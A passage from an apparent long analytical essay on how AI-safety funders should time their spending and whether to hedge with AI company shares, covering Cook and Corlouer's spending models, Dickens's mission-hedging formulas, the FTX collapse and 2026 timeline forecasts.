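The table gives the average share of capital to spend each year from 2022 to 2030. The figure in brackets is the gain in the discounted chance of success over a funder who spends a constant 4% a year. The difficulty levels correspond to a 25%, 10% or 4% chance of success if AGI had arrived in 2022.

| Difficulty | Median AGI date 2030 | Median 2040 | Median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
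| Easy | 25% (+38%) | 18% (+18%) | 15% (+12%) |
| Medium | 30% (+39%) | 12% (+15%) | 10% (+12%) |
| Hard | 35% (+12%) | 8% (+6%) | 5% (+2%) |

The spending shares are approximate, and those for the hard cases vary by a few percentage points across the text. Cook and Corlouer concluded that funders should together spend at least 5% of their capital a year on AI risk, and in some cases up to 35%. At the time, funders were spending at most 3%. The best schedule usually did 5–15% better than spending only the growth on the capital. Their summary gives a gain of 15–50% over the community's projected spending, which is higher than most of the gains in the table.

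If safety is harder, the funder spends faster when AGI is near and slower when it is far off. With a hard problem and little time, it spends fastest, to get past the flat part of the curve before AGI arrives. With more time, it saves until it can afford to reach the steep part.

Cook chose the inputs after "at least five minutes thinking about each, sometimes no more". He later drew nearly all of them at random from wide ranges and looked for a spending schedule that did well on average. The best constant spending rate was 4–6% a year, and the best two-stage plan was about 8% until 2030 and 6% afterwards. He used few samples, but a funder who doubts any single set of guesses should give this result more weight than the 35%.

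A second model in the same work offers less support than the summary implies. In this model, the funder does immediately useful work by drawing on a stock of skills, people and trust as well as money. The funder should use up 5–10% of that stock a year with a 2030 median, but no more than about 3% with a 2040 or 2050 median.

The 3% figure for actual spending is also uncertain. Open Philanthropy spent $80 million on AI risk in 2021, and the FTX Future Fund, a new foundation, had spent about $31 million since it began. Together that is a little under 3% of the $4 billion that Cook assumed donors had committed to AI safety. His range for the committed money was $1 billion to $15 billion, which would put the rate between 11% and less than 1%. If the total was only $1 billion, funders were already spending faster than his averaged model recommends.

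### Returns, new donors and the size of the fund

Cook and Corlouer found that the best spending rate fell when they cut the growth of capital from 20% a year to 10% or 5%, though it stayed above the community's rate. With simple diminishing returns, a lower investment return is a reason to spend sooner. The S-shaped curve probably explains the difference, because a funder who expects less money in total is further from the steep part and has to save to get there.

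Their 20% annual growth rate came mostly from the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. They estimated that donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, had $10 billion in 2015 and $32.3 billion in mid-2022, including Bankman-Fried's $17 billion. FTX went bankrupt less than three weeks after the model appeared. Without his money, the total would have grown about 6% a year since 2015.

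The growth rate also combines investment returns with money from new donors. New donors bring the same money whether or not existing funders save, but the model applies the full rate to every saved dollar, which makes waiting look better than it is. New money also lowers the value of each dollar given in later years, which in 2025 became a central argument for giving early. Cook and Corlouer tried adding new funders on a fixed schedule and doubted, based on preliminary runs, that this would change their advice much.

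A donor with a small share of the money faces a simpler choice than the single funder in these models. Trammell suggested in the interview that such a donor should spend everything if they think the field is spending too slowly, and save everything if they think it is spending too fast.

Cook and Corlouer also reported that the chance of success is 0.317 with the $4 billion fund they assumed, 0.219 with $2 billion, 0.386 with $6 billion and 0.668 with $40 billion. On these figures, a 15% gain from better timing raises the chance of success about as much as having a third more money.

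In the model, a funder who takes an even bet on gaining or losing half its capital ends up with an average chance of 0.303, about 5% lower than without the bet. Owning volatile AI shares could lower the chance by a similar amount, unless the shares tend to rise when AGI is near. The model cannot be used to test whether they do, because its investment returns are unrelated to the date of AGI.

The model also leaves out the possibility that grants could delay AGI or that academics could solve part of the problem unprompted. Cook and Corlouer thought the second omission was the model's biggest weakness, especially for long timelines.

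They did consider keeping money for a "fire alarm", a short period when everyone knows AGI is about to arrive. Being able to spend 10% of the fund in a final six months raised the chance of success by 36%, and 20% over a final year raised it by 56%. These figures are unreliable because Cook gave research a different exponent after the alarm (0.05 instead of 0.3), which makes the comparison between the two periods depend on the unit of money. By his formula, $100 million a year buys about three times as much research before the alarm as after it if spending is measured in millions of dollars, and 100 times as much if it is measured in dollars. This problem does not affect the main results, which assume no alarm.

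### What accurate timelines are worth

Cook's *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (December 2022) calculated how much a funder loses by planning for the wrong AGI date. He compared a short forecast, with a median of 2027 and a 25% chance of AGI by 2025, with one from the forecasting site Metaculus, which had a median of 2039. For each, he found the best spending schedule and calculated how well it would do if the other forecast were right.

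If a funder nearly certain of the Metaculus forecast becomes convinced of the short one, changing its spending to match raises its chance of success, by its own estimate, by 40% (35% in the worked example). A funder who moves the other way gains 20%. Both gains are about as large as the gain from replacing the community's spending with the best schedule.

Smaller changes of mind are worth little. A funder that raises its probability of short timelines from 40% to 60% after months of study would hardly change its spending. Cook found that a funder gains most from changing its mind when safety is hard and it is wrongly confident of short timelines, because it would otherwise spend money that could have grown for years. Yet he thought that funders in 2022 were spending so much less than even the best schedule for medium timelines that spending a little more made sense on either forecast.

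### The forecasts of 2026

When Cook and Corlouer wrote, the median forecast for AGI on Metaculus was 2040, about 17 years away. In July 2026, the site's median for the first general AI system was October 2032, about six years away. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reported a much later median date among experts, 2050, using a demanding definition of AGI and assuming that it arrives before 2100.

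A version of the model simple enough to solve by hand shows how much this matters. Suppose the funder knows that AGI will arrive in T years, spends only on research, and loses none of it to decay. If it moves a dollar to a later year, the dollar grows, but it arrives in a year when spending is already higher and each dollar buys less. The two effects balance when spending rises by r/(1 − η) a year. The share of capital to spend at the start, as a yearly rate, is then

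k / (e^(kT) − 1), where k = rη/(1 − η)

With Cook's η of 0.3, this gives:

| Return on capital | 24 years to AGI (2050) | 17 years (Metaculus, 2022) | 6 years (Metaculus, 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.2% | 4.9% | 15.6% |
| 8.5% | 2.6% | 4.2% | 14.9% |
| 20% | 1.3% | 2.6% | 12.7% |

Shortening the timeline from 17 years to six at least triples the starting rate of spending and makes the return on capital much less important. With 24 years to go, a funder who expects a 20% annual return should start at less than half the rate of one who expects 5%, but with six years to go the gap is only about three percentage points. A donor who believes the Metaculus forecast therefore has little reason to hold back grants just because AI shares might keep growing quickly. A real funder does not know when AGI will arrive and should start somewhat faster than these rates, in case it comes early.

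A six-year forecast is closest to the full model's 2030 column, which was eight years away in 2022. The best spending rates in that column were 25–35% a year. Even the 2050 forecast gives 5–15%, and both ranges are well above 3%.

The amount of money has changed too. Cook and Corlouer found that a funder with $40 billion should spend a much larger share each year than one with $400 million. If about a ninth of the $370 billion that Ransohoff counted went to AI safety, the field would have about $40 billion. Spending 30% of that in a year would be $12 billion, six times what Coefficient expected to give to all its causes in 2026. Cook and Corlouer assumed that diminishing returns would be equally steep every year, although they noted that funders already lacked people to vet projects. Grantmakers are still scarce, so much of the $12 billion would probably go to weak projects or to groups that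 could not yet use it.

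## 2022: models of how much to hedge

Roth Tran showed that a foundation can gain by holding more of an offending company than an ordinary investor would, but not whether the extra should be 1% of the endowment or 50%. In 2021 and 2022, several people on the Effective Altruism Forum tried to estimate how much. Michael Dickens, who also built one of the spending models, did most of this research. He concluded that AI safety donors as a group should probably own some extra AI shares, but that most would gain more by first fixing an ordinary investment mistake, keeping too much money in one company.

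### Volatility drag

In July 2021 Jonas Vollmer posted a spreadsheet in the comments under *A generalized strategy of ‘mission hedging’*. He assumed that AI companies return 20% a year for ten years if AI timelines are short and less than the global market if timelines are long, with an average return no higher than the market's. He also assumed that a dollar of grants does ten times as much good if timelines are short, and that the good done grows with the logarithm of the money. On these assumptions, owning AI companies was as good as earning an extra 2% a year.

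Dickens replied that the spreadsheet made the AI portfolio grow too fast, because large swings reduce compound growth. The loss is called *volatility drag*, and for lognormal prices (explained below) its size is

compound growth = average yearly return − ½ × volatility²

In his example, the global market has 15% volatility and compounds at 5% a year, so its average return is 5% + ½ × 0.15², or about 6.1%. AI shares have the same average return but 30% volatility, so they compound at 6.1% − ½ × 0.30², or about 1.6%. After ten years, $100 in the market typically becomes $165, and $100 in AI shares becomes $118. The average outcome is $185 for both, because a few very large gains pull up the average for AI shares. The drag therefore matters to a donor whose extra dollars do less good as the total grows, but hardly at all to one who cares only about the average amount.

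When Dickens put the lower growth rate into Vollmer's spreadsheet, the gain of 2% a year became a loss of 1.1%. But if a dollar did 100 times as much good in the short-timelines world, instead of ten times, the AI portfolio was worth an extra 24% a year even with the lower growth rate. The result depended almost entirely on this multiplier, which nobody had measured.

Hillebrandt doubted that the drag would be that large, citing a finding that fifty randomly chosen shares provide about 90% of the benefit of full diversification. Dickens correctly answered that fifty companies chosen because they all depend on AI are much less diversified than fifty random ones. Hillebrandt also thought that 20% a year was far too low for a world in which AI changes the economy as much as the industrial revolution did. If so, the case for hedging depends on rare and extreme gains.

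Dickens then wrote a solver to find the best split between AI shares and the global market for a donor who does not borrow. It put 8.2% in AI shares and the rest in the market. He called the inputs fairly arbitrary and said it was easy to get a higher or lower figure. He gave a 50% chance that the best portfolio held at least 10% in mission hedges and a 20% chance that it held only mission hedges.

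### A formula for the size of the hedge

In 2022 he replaced the spreadsheet with a general model. He began with a problem the economist Robert Merton solved in 1969, how an investor should divide money between risky assets and cash. Prices in the model are *lognormal*, meaning their logarithms follow a bell curve. This standard simplification understates the chance of a crash. The investor has a fixed *risk aversion*, γ, which sets how fast the value of an extra dollar falls as wealth grows. If wealth doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much when γ is 1 and a quarter as much when γ is 2.

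Dickens added a mission target, b, which for an AI safety funder is the pace of AI progress. With W for wealth, his utility function (the measure of how good each outcome is) simplifies to

U = −b / ((γ − 1) × W^(γ − 1))

With γ = 2 this is −b/W, so the harm is proportional to b, and doubling the money halves it. U cannot rise above zero, because a donor cannot prevent more than all of the harm. One more dollar adds b / W^γ to U, so the value per dollar doubles when the pace of AI doubles.

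The donor can buy the mean-variance optimal portfolio, which Dickens took to be roughly a global share index, and a hedge that tends to rise with b but is uncorrelated with that portfolio. In practice, hedging means holding more of certain companies than an index fund does. In his example, an ordinary investor has 10% in the oil company Exxon and 90% in an index of American shares. Putting a tenth of the money into the hedge changes this to 19% in Exxon, 71% in the index and 10% in cash.

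The best holdings, as shares of wealth, are

diversified portfolio = μ / (γ × σ²)

hedge = ρ × σ_b / (γ × σ_h)

Here μ is the diversified portfolio's expected return (above a risk-free rate that Dickens set to zero), σ is its volatility, σ_h is the hedge's volatility, σ_b is the mission target's volatility, and ρ is the correlation between the hedge and the target.

To see where the hedge formula comes from, suppose that the donor puts a share w of the fund into the hedge. Each year this is worth about as much as a certain extra return of

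w × ρσ_bσ_h − ½γ × w²σ_h²

The product ρσ_bσ_h is the covariance between the hedge and the pace of AI, and it acts as a bonus on top of the asset's ordinary return. The penalty for risk, ½γw²σ_h², grows with the square of the holding, so it eventually exceeds the bonus. The formula gives the holding at which one more dollar in the hedge adds as much penalty as bonus. A stronger correlation or a more volatile target makes the best holding larger. A more volatile hedge makes it smaller, because fewer dollars provide the same protection. The expected speed of AI progress does not appear in the formula, because progress that everybody expects raises the value per dollar in every state of the world and leaves nothing to hedge.

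If the hedge has a correlation of 0.3 with the pace of AI, volatility is 15% for the pace of AI and 25% for the hedge, and γ is 1.5, the best holding is 12% of the fund. That holding is worth (ρσ_b)² / 2γ, or about 0.07% a year, which is less than $7 million a year on a $10 billion fund. Doubling either the correlation or the volatility of the pace of AI quadruples the gain.

Dickens tried correlations from 0.25 to 0.9 and target volatilities from 3%, his estimate for the growth of carbon dioxide emissions, to 20%, his upper figure for AI. The hedge made up 1.7% to 29% of the money invested, and most of these portfolios relied on heavy borrowing. In the case most favourable to hedging, with a γ of 2, the donor held 124% of the fund in diversified assets and 50% in the hedge.

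The formula also assumes that the value per dollar rises in proportion to the target. An expert told Dickens that the value per dollar of removing carbon dioxide from the air grows roughly with the square root of its concentration, which would halve the size of the best hedge. If the value per dollar falls when AI speeds up, the donor should own fewer AI shares than an ordinary investor. Dickens called this *mission leveraging*, because the donor then has the most money when things are going well.

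### The evidence Dickens used for AI

The formula gives the ideal holding for a donor who can rearrange everything at once. Dickens thought altruistic donors as a group would need at least ten years to do that, so he asked where a donor who sells a little of an unsuitable holding today should put the money. He assumed that half of the group's money was in a *legacy asset*, such as shares in a company the donor founded, and half was in a diversified portfolio. He thought almost nobody was deliberately hedging AI. The answer depended on how much the pace of AI varies, how closely an investment can track that pace, and how the value of a grant changes with it.

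For the pace of AI he used three kinds of data:

| Measure | Data | Volatility per year |
|---|---|---|
| Industry revenue, as a stand-in for an industry's progress | 66 American industries, 1973–2013 | 18–20% |
| Scores on AI benchmarks | Dozens of tests, 1985–2019 | 15% |
| Forecasts of AGI on Metaculus | Changes in the forecast over time | 4% |
| Forecasts of AGI on Metaculus | Disagreement among forecasters | 9% |

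The revenue data are plentiful but only loosely related to the arrival of AGI. The forecasts are about its arrival directly, but there were few of them, and Dickens had to convert a date into a speed by dividing 1 by the number of years left. He settled on a range of about 4% to 20%.

Finding an investment that tracks AI progress was harder. In 2022 the leading research was done at companies such as Google, where AI had little effect on the share price, and the oldest of about a dozen AI funds had started in 2014. So he looked at industries in general and found an average correlation of 0.21 between an industry's revenue and its share returns, which fell to 0.04 after he subtracted the movement of the whole market. Semiconductor shares had a correlation of 0.17 with benchmark scores, compared with 0.15 for the S&P 500, so a hedger would gain little by choosing chip shares over an index fund.

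These weak figures fit his earlier warning that an industry's output can grow without raising its share prices. Even so, Dickens (2021) found in *Mission Hedgers Want to Hedge Quantity, Not Price* that oil company shares seemed to work as a climate hedge, and to work better than oil futures, though he was unsure of the data. For AI, he thought a carefully chosen portfolio might reach a correlation of 0.4 or 0.5. A bank could sell a contract that pays out directly on AI progress, but he expected it to cost more than the closer match was worth.

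He had no data on how the value of a grant depends on the pace of AI, so he compared research to drawing ideas from an urn, any of which might turn out to be crucial. If AGI is far off, somebody else would probably draw the same idea later, so the grant changes little. With half as much time, there are half as many later draws, so the grant matters about twice as much. The analogy supports the proportional rule in the formula, but it leaves out research that takes a fixed number of years to finish, which loses its value when time runs short.

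He also tried a function in which the donor's money keeps compounding until AGI arrives. Under that function, the hedge did worse than ordinary investing on every plausible set of inputs, and could do better only if its volatility was around 300%. He thought this function might be more accurate, but used the proportional one for his main results because hedging could do better under it.

### Why the leveraged portfolio usually won

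To compare investments fairly, Dickens used leverage to bring them all to 30% volatility, about twice that of the global stock market. The global market portfolio, which contains bonds as well as shares, has an expected return of 5% and a volatility of 9%. A donor who borrows at 2% and holds 3.3 times as much of it can expect about 12% a year. The hedge, a basket of AI shares with a 7% expected return and 25% volatility, needs little leverage to reach 30% volatility, and its expected return is then about 8%, four percentage points lower.

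Under an extension of his formula, the value of putting one more dollar into an asset is its expected return, plus its covariance with the pace of AI, minus γ times its covariance with everything the donor already owns. The table applies this to his inputs, with a γ of 2, 15% volatility for the pace of AI and a correlation of 0.3 for the AI shares. All figures in the table are in percentage points a year.

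| Where the next dollar goes | Expected return | Bonus for moving with AI | Cost of risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legacy asset | 7.0 | 0.9 | −14.4 | −6.5 |
| AI shares at 30% volatility | 8.0 | 1.35 | −11.7 | −2.35 |
| Global portfolio at 30% volatility | 12.0 | 0 | −14.4 | −2.4 |

Selling the legacy asset gains about four points a year, and here it makes no difference whether the donor reinvests in AI shares or the global portfolio. The totals are negative because 30% volatility is too high for a donor this averse to risk. With these inputs, a donor who held only the global portfolio would do best at about 17% volatility.

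In the table's calculation, the hedge wins only if the correlation multiplied by the volatility of AI progress exceeds about 4.3%. That requires a correlation of 0.22 at 20% volatility, 0.29 at 15% and 0.43 at 10%. Dickens's full model gave slightly higher thresholds of 0.25, 0.3 and 0.5, and below 10% volatility he found no plausible correlation that was high enough. He also tested a *factor portfolio*, which favours cheap shares and shares that have risen recently and adds a fund that follows market trends. He expected it to return 19% at the same volatility, and against this portfolio the hedge lost even on optimistic inputs. A foundation with billions of dollars is unlikely to find a strategy that performs this well and can absorb that much money.

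He explained why mission hedging helps less than ordinary hedging by comparing the donor with a bakery. A bakery with a 10% profit margin loses about half its profit if the price of wheat rises by 5%, and wheat futures track that price almost exactly. If AI advances 5% faster than expected, the donor's dollar becomes only about 5% more valuable, and AI shares track AI progress poorly.

Overall, he thought it 70% likely that AI safety donors should not move more money into mission hedges, and 60% likely that they should not hold extra AI shares for any reason.

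### Assumptions that reverse the result

The result depends on the donor being able to borrow cheaply. Without leverage the global portfolio returns only 5%, less than the 7% from AI shares, and Dickens agreed that a donor who cannot borrow should probably choose the hedge. In his general model, however, such a donor should hedge only in extreme cases, because the hedge was a bet on AI shares against the rest of the market, with an expected return of zero, and buying it meant giving up an 8% return. The two answers differ because the donor gives up a different investment in each. AI shares offer a higher return than a mixture of shares and bonds, but about the same return as a global share index with more risk, so the case for choosing them over the index depends on the correlation.

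Few foundations are likely to use as much leverage as the comparison assumes. A well-diversified portfolio at 30% volatility would have lost about 85% of its value in the Great Depression and 70% in 2008. Michael Wulfsohn wrote in a comment on another of Dickens's posts that pension funds, endowments and charitable foundations seldom borrow directly to invest.

The hedge also does better if AI companies beat the market by enough. With a correlation of 0.2 and 10% volatility, AI shares have to return only one percentage point a year more than the stock market to match the leveraged global portfolio. To match the factor portfolio, they have to beat the market by ten points, or by three on favourable assumptions about the hedge. Dickens pointed out that a donor who buys AI shares for this reason is making an ordinary bet that investors underestimate AI. That bet can be wrong even when the hedge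 works as intended.

Finally, the value of a grant may vary much more than 20% a year. Vollmer's tenfold difference between short and long timelines corresponds to about 36% a year if the two are equally likely and the uncertainty builds up evenly over ten years. The hedge would then need a correlation of only about 0.12. Most of the disagreement between the two men comes from this input.

### The cost of holding a single share

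Dickens was more certain that donors should sell their legacy holdings than about what they should buy. In *The Risk of Concentrating Wealth in a Single Asset* (2022), he measured the volatility of American shares from 1960 to 2015. It averaged 27% a year for the largest 1% of companies, 40% for other large ones and 64% for the smallest, compared with about 16% for the American market as a whole. The owner of an average single share took two to three times the market's risk for the same expected return.

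He illustrated the difference with an investor in 1973 who was willing to bear 30% volatility. Over the next 40 years, $100 in a single share would have become $4,500 on average, and $100 in the global market portfolio with threefold leverage would have become $114,000. The comparison overstates the benefit of diversification, because the period was unusually good for bonds and the calculation assumes borrowing at the risk-free rate. Most of the gap comes from the leverage, so it has little relevance to a foundation that does not borrow. The extra risk of holding a single share, however, applies to every investor.

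Selling also triggers capital gains tax. Allowing for risk and assuming more moderate leverage, Dickens estimated that diversifying takes 4.4 years to make up for a 15% tax and 11.1 years to make up for the 33.3% that a rich Californian pays. A donor who expects AGI in six years might not have time to recover the higher tax. But donors can largely avoid the tax by giving the shares to a charity, a foundation or a donor-advised fund, which can sell them without paying it.

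His main exception was that a founder or employee of a small private company may be right to keep its shares if no other donor funding the same work can buy them. An altruist should care about the combined wealth of all those donors, and the shares make that combined portfolio more diversified even though the holder's own is concentrated. This argument fails once many donors with the same aims own the same company. In 2022 he estimated that altruists had about $30 billion in concentrated holdings, and that diversifying them would be worth roughly $500 million to $1 billion a year in extra donations.

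### Correlation with other donors' money

*When to diversify?* made the combined portfolio the centre of the argument. Its authors drafted it before FTX collapsed and published it afterwards, when the danger of depending on one fortune was obvious. They expressed each holding's effect on value per dollar as a *mission-correlated return*, which comes from the same covariance identity as the hedge:

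mission-correlated return = correlation with value per dollar × volatility of the holding × volatility of value per dollar

The value of a dollar can change because the problem gets worse or because other donors get richer. The post estimated these two factors separately, since they can have opposite effects on what a donor should hold. For an AI safety donor, it gave AI shares a bonus of about 1% a year (range 0.4% to 3%) because they tend to rise when the need for safety work rises. It gave any very risky holding that already made up 30% of altruists' combined wealth a penalty of about 10% a year (range 2% to 24%). When such a holding does well, other donors can fund the best projects themselves, and when it crashes, good projects go unfunded and its owner has little to give.

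The penalty follows from diminishing returns. If the good done grows with the logarithm of the field's total money, the value of a dollar falls by about 1% when the total rises by 1%. An asset with volatility σ that makes up a fraction s of the total then has a penalty of about s × σ² a year. If a large company's stock has 40% volatility and makes up 30% of the total, the penalty is 4.8% a year, several times the bonus. At the same 30%, a penalty of 10% implies volatility of nearly 60%.

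For a general risk aversion γ, the penalty is γ × s × σ², which cancels the bonus when s = ρσ_b / (γσ). This is Dickens's formula for the best hedge, so the formula gives the share of the whole field's money that should be in the hedge, on top of any AI shares in an ordinary index fund. A single donor should buy if the field holds less than that share and sell if it holds more, regardless of what the donor's own account holds. The table gives the share for hedge assets with 25% volatility and a γ of 1.5.

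| Correlation with AI progress | Value per dollar varies 5% a year | 15% | 20% | 36% (Vollmer's tenfold difference) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3% | 8% | 11% | 19% |
| 0.3 | 4% | 12% | 16% | 29% |
| 0.5 | 7% | 20% | 27% | 48% |

Small donors have the most freedom to act on this. Their own gains do not noticeably change how much good an extra dollar does, so in theory they can take far more risk than a billionaire. *When to diversify?* advised against taking this very far, because many small donors might reason the same way and together shift the total. It still suggested that a donor devoted to AI risk might reasonably hold 20% in AI shares. For a donor who gives to whatever cause looks best, it recommended a portfolio as uncorrelated as possible with other altruists' money, which at the time meant owning less technology stock and cryptocurrency.

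A larger bonus is possible when one company dominates a field. Their hypothetical donor cared about space governance and owned SpaceX shares, which earned a bonus of 8% a year because the donor's grants became more useful as the company grew. They chose the inputs to show how large the effect could be and did not claim to have measured it.

### The inputs since 2022

Dickens's lowest estimate of how much the pace of AI varies, 4% a year, now looks much too small. In July 2026 the Metaculus median put AGI six years away, while the October 2022 median would have put it about 13.5 years away. Dickens measures the pace of AI as 1 divided by the years left, and by that measure AI was advancing more than twice as fast as forecasters had expected. With volatility of 4% a year, the pace would typically have differed from expectations by about 8% over that period. If the actual change was typical,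 it implies volatility of about 40% a year, which is close to Vollmer's assumption. One revision is not enough to establish that figure, and it does not show that a safety grant became twice as useful. Still, a donor who uses 5% or 10% in the formula today would need a good reason.

Dickens assumed that borrowing would cost 2%, which was more than his broker charged at the time, but interest rates rose sharply within months. His comparison does not change if expected returns on shares and bonds rose by the same amount, as he thought bond yields would. Each percentage point of extra borrowing cost without a matching rise in expected returns would lower the leveraged global portfolio's return by 2.3 points and that of AI shares by only 0.2. One such point would be enough to make AI shares the better investment in his model, even if they had no correlation with AI progress.

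Of the inputs to his model, what donors own has changed most. He treated the legacy asset and the AI hedge as different things with a correlation of 0.7, but for funders whose wealth is in Anthropic or OpenAI equity, they are nearly the same thing. If the correlation is close to 1, buying more AI shares no longer spreads the donor's risk, and the threshold for the hedge to win rises from 4.3% to about 13%. If AI progress has a volatility of 15%, reaching that threshold would take a correlation of almost 0.9 between the hedge and AI progress.

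The field as a whole also holds far more AI equity than the formula recommends. If the $40 billion of lab equity that might go to AI safety is added to the $4 billion that Cook assumed for 2022, about 90% of the field's money would be in two companies, almost twice the highest percentage in the table.

A donor could still defend such a holding by expecting lab shares to beat the market by a wide margin. At 40% volatility and a γ of 1.5, putting 90% of the portfolio in lab shares makes sense only if they earn nearly 22 percentage points a year more than their market risk alone would justify. The link with AI progress accounts for about two of those points on Dickens's middling inputs, and about seven with a correlation of 0.5 and Vollmer's tenfold difference. The remaining 15 to 20 points would have to come from investors continuing to underestimate the labs.

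## 2022–2026: whether AI stocks pay off when safety money is needed

The biggest AI safety funders became much poorer in 2022. The assets available to Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) fell by roughly half that year, according to Berger's *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (2024), and much of the loss came from the fall in Meta's share price. In November, FTX went bankrupt and its Future Fund collapsed. Open Philanthropy had expected the Future Fund to eventually give away tens of billions of dollars, so it cut its estimate of future spending on catastrophic risks by more than half. It paused its own new commitments in that area until early 2023, and after the collapse it raised its standard for grants.

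The need for safety funding had not fallen. OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 days after FTX's bankruptcy. Shares in Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, had fallen by as much as 60% during the year. Even a donor who had bought them to hedge against fast AI progress would have been short of money just as that progress became obvious.

Open Philanthropy's total grants rose from about $400 million in 2021 to more than $650 million in 2022, according to Coefficient Giving's *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*. It cut planned spending instead, mostly on global health. In July, with its assets already down about 40%, Berger and Favaloro (2022), in *Update on Our Planned Allocation to GiveWell's Recommended Charities in 2022*, announced $350 million for the charities that the evaluator GiveWell recommends, down from a tentative plan of $500 million. Health grants are easy to scale up and tend to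 be about equally good, so a slightly stricter standard rules out many of them. Grants on catastrophic risks vary more in quality, and the best ones pass any reasonable standard. AI safety therefore has some protection from cuts at a foundation that also funds global health, but not with a donor who funds only AI safety.

By the logarithmic rule of thumb that Berger also uses, the loss of the Future Fund more than doubled the value of a dollar from the remaining funders of work on catastrophic risks. A donor whose wealth had held steady through 2022 could have done a lot of good with it in January 2023.

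2022 is only one bad year, and the losses came as much from rising interest rates, a fraud and trouble at Meta as from anything in AI. By the spring of 2024, Nvidia's shares had tripled in twelve months. Donors who could wait did well out of AI shares, but those with salaries to pay at the start of 2023 had to sell near the bottom.

### Is a dollar worth more if AI arrives soon?

Mission hedging with AI shares makes sense only if a dollar does more good when AI arrives sooner. Hillebrandt had warned that this might hold only up to a point. Forethought's research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) goes further, comparing how much effect an effort to make AI go well has in worlds where AI takes over all AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

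Forethought accepts the usual reasons for concentrating on the 2027 world, which are that the danger of an AI takeover is greater there and that fewer people are working on it. But although safety donors in that world would be rich from their lab shares, they couldn't spend most of the money well in time, because new organisations take years to build and researchers take years to train. By 2035 funders would have had time to do both. Progress after AI automates research would probably also be slower then, which might let funders employ AI systems as safety researchers for a good while. They could spend far more on hiring AI systems than on hiring people.

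The paper also considers how good the future would be if no AI took over, which earlier discussions mostly left out. Preventing a takeover is worth more if that future would be better. The paper estimates its value by multiplying four probabilities: that no tiny group seizes nearly all power, that no other catastrophe intervenes, that the people in charge have good enough values, and that society reflects on those values without going badly wrong. One author's figures for 2027 are 76%, 97%, 57% and 50%, which multiply to 0.21.

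| | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First author | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| Second author | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

(The first author's published figure for 2045 is 0.14, but the four inputs multiply to 0.16.) On these estimates, a grant has to cut takeover risk by 30% to 50% more in the 2027 world than in the 2035 world to do as much good. Forethought thinks experienced researchers who can start at once may manage that, but doubts that funders can. It advises funders to plan for dates nearer 2035. For work meant to improve a future without a takeover, such as preventing coups, it tentatively favours even later dates.

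How much this damages the hedge depends on how the worlds rank. In the invented example below, AI automates research by 2027, 2035 or 2045, and the three dates are equally likely. A fund of AI shares is worth $200 million in the first case, $100 million in the second and $30 million in the third. A diversified fund is worth $110 million in every case, the same as the average for the AI shares. Good is measured in millions of units.

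| Good per dollar in 2027, 2035 and 2045 | AI shares | Diversified fund |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1 (the hedger's assumption) | 277 | 220 |
| 2, 3, 1 (Forethought's ranking for preventing takeover) | 243 | 220 |
| 1, 2, 3 (Forethought's ranking for improving the future) | 163 | 220 |

The hedge keeps less than half of its advantage for takeover money and does harm for the rest. But applying Forethought's ranking this way partly double counts the benefit of waiting, because one of its reasons for preferring later dates is that money has longer to grow, and the example already includes that growth in the value of the funds. Its points about hiring and the state of the future do affect the value of a dollar when a donor spends it.

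The authors call this a rough note and describe several of their inputs as "illegible guesses". They say they could easily rank the 2027 world first if they repeated the exercise on another day. I mainly conclude that the tenfold advantage Vollmer gave to short timelines is hard to defend for a fund of billions, though it may be about right for a small donor who knows a good researcher in need of a salary.

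### Do AI shares rise when AI arrives soon?

In 2024, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, argued that AI shares might crash because AI companies had spent so much on chips that they needed hundreds of billions of dollars in software revenue within a couple of years. He thought a sell-off could start if revenue failed to double in a year, even if the models kept improving. He used the price of options on Nvidia to estimate a chance of about 15% that its shares would halve within a year. A reader who used a different method on the same market got 5%, and others doubted the data behind that figure.

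Todd himself held about half of his shares in AI companies. He argued that if AI began to transform the economy, AI companies might grow from 5% of the stock market to more than half. Their owners would then do about ten times as well as someone who held the whole index. This best case for the hedge depends on the largest changes AI might bring.

He also wrote that a 50% fall in AI shares might lengthen his forecast for transformative AI by a couple of years, without much changing his view of how much money AI safety should get. That is bad for a donor who holds AI shares as a hedge. If the forecast moved from ten years to twelve, the pace of AI, which Dickens measures as 1 divided by the years left, would fall by 17%, while the donor's AI shares would fall by 50%.

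*Does EA's funding base have the wrong correlation structure?*, an April 2026 question on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that donations matter most in worlds where AGI goes badly, and that AI shares would probably collapse in those worlds. It mentions the obvious reply, that AI shares are most likely to fall because AI turns out weaker than people expected, but answers it only by pointing to "the technical evidence".

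The claim does not separate the years before an AI catastrophe from the time after it. Once AI has caused a catastrophe that nobody can undo, the price of AI shares no longer matters. Donors need money in the years before, when a fast and dangerous race may keep the shares rising sharply until near the end. One of Todd's critics expected disaster to follow the boom by only a few months, which would leave little time to spend the gains. The claim is stronger for visible accidents that leave time to act. In 2023 Trammell, who made the case for patient philanthropy, also pointed out that a boom in AI shares might mean either that AI is advancing dangerously fast or that companies have it well under control, in which case safety money is needed less.

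### What a crash would mean for the need

AI shares can fall because AI disappoints, which leaves a funder with less money but more time. They can also fall because of a recession or higher interest rates, which leave the need for safety work about the same. Any crash would slow AI somewhat, since start-ups without revenue would struggle to raise money. Selling AI shares beforehand would only partly protect a funder, as Todd pointed out, because other speculative investments would probably fall too.

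An accident can lower the labs' share prices while raising the need for safety grants, because governments then want technical advice quickly and may briefly be willing to pass laws they would otherwise reject. Regulation without an accident is harder to classify. A law that makes AI much safer lowers both the share price and the need for grants, so the hedge works as intended, but a clumsy law may lower only the share price.

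The labs that donors hold shares in can also lose their lead. Forethought thinks that the longer AI takes, the more likely it is that other companies, a government project or Chinese developers overtake today's front-runners. Anthropic's shares could then fall while AI progress as a whole sped up, which would especially hurt a funder whose money is all in one lab.

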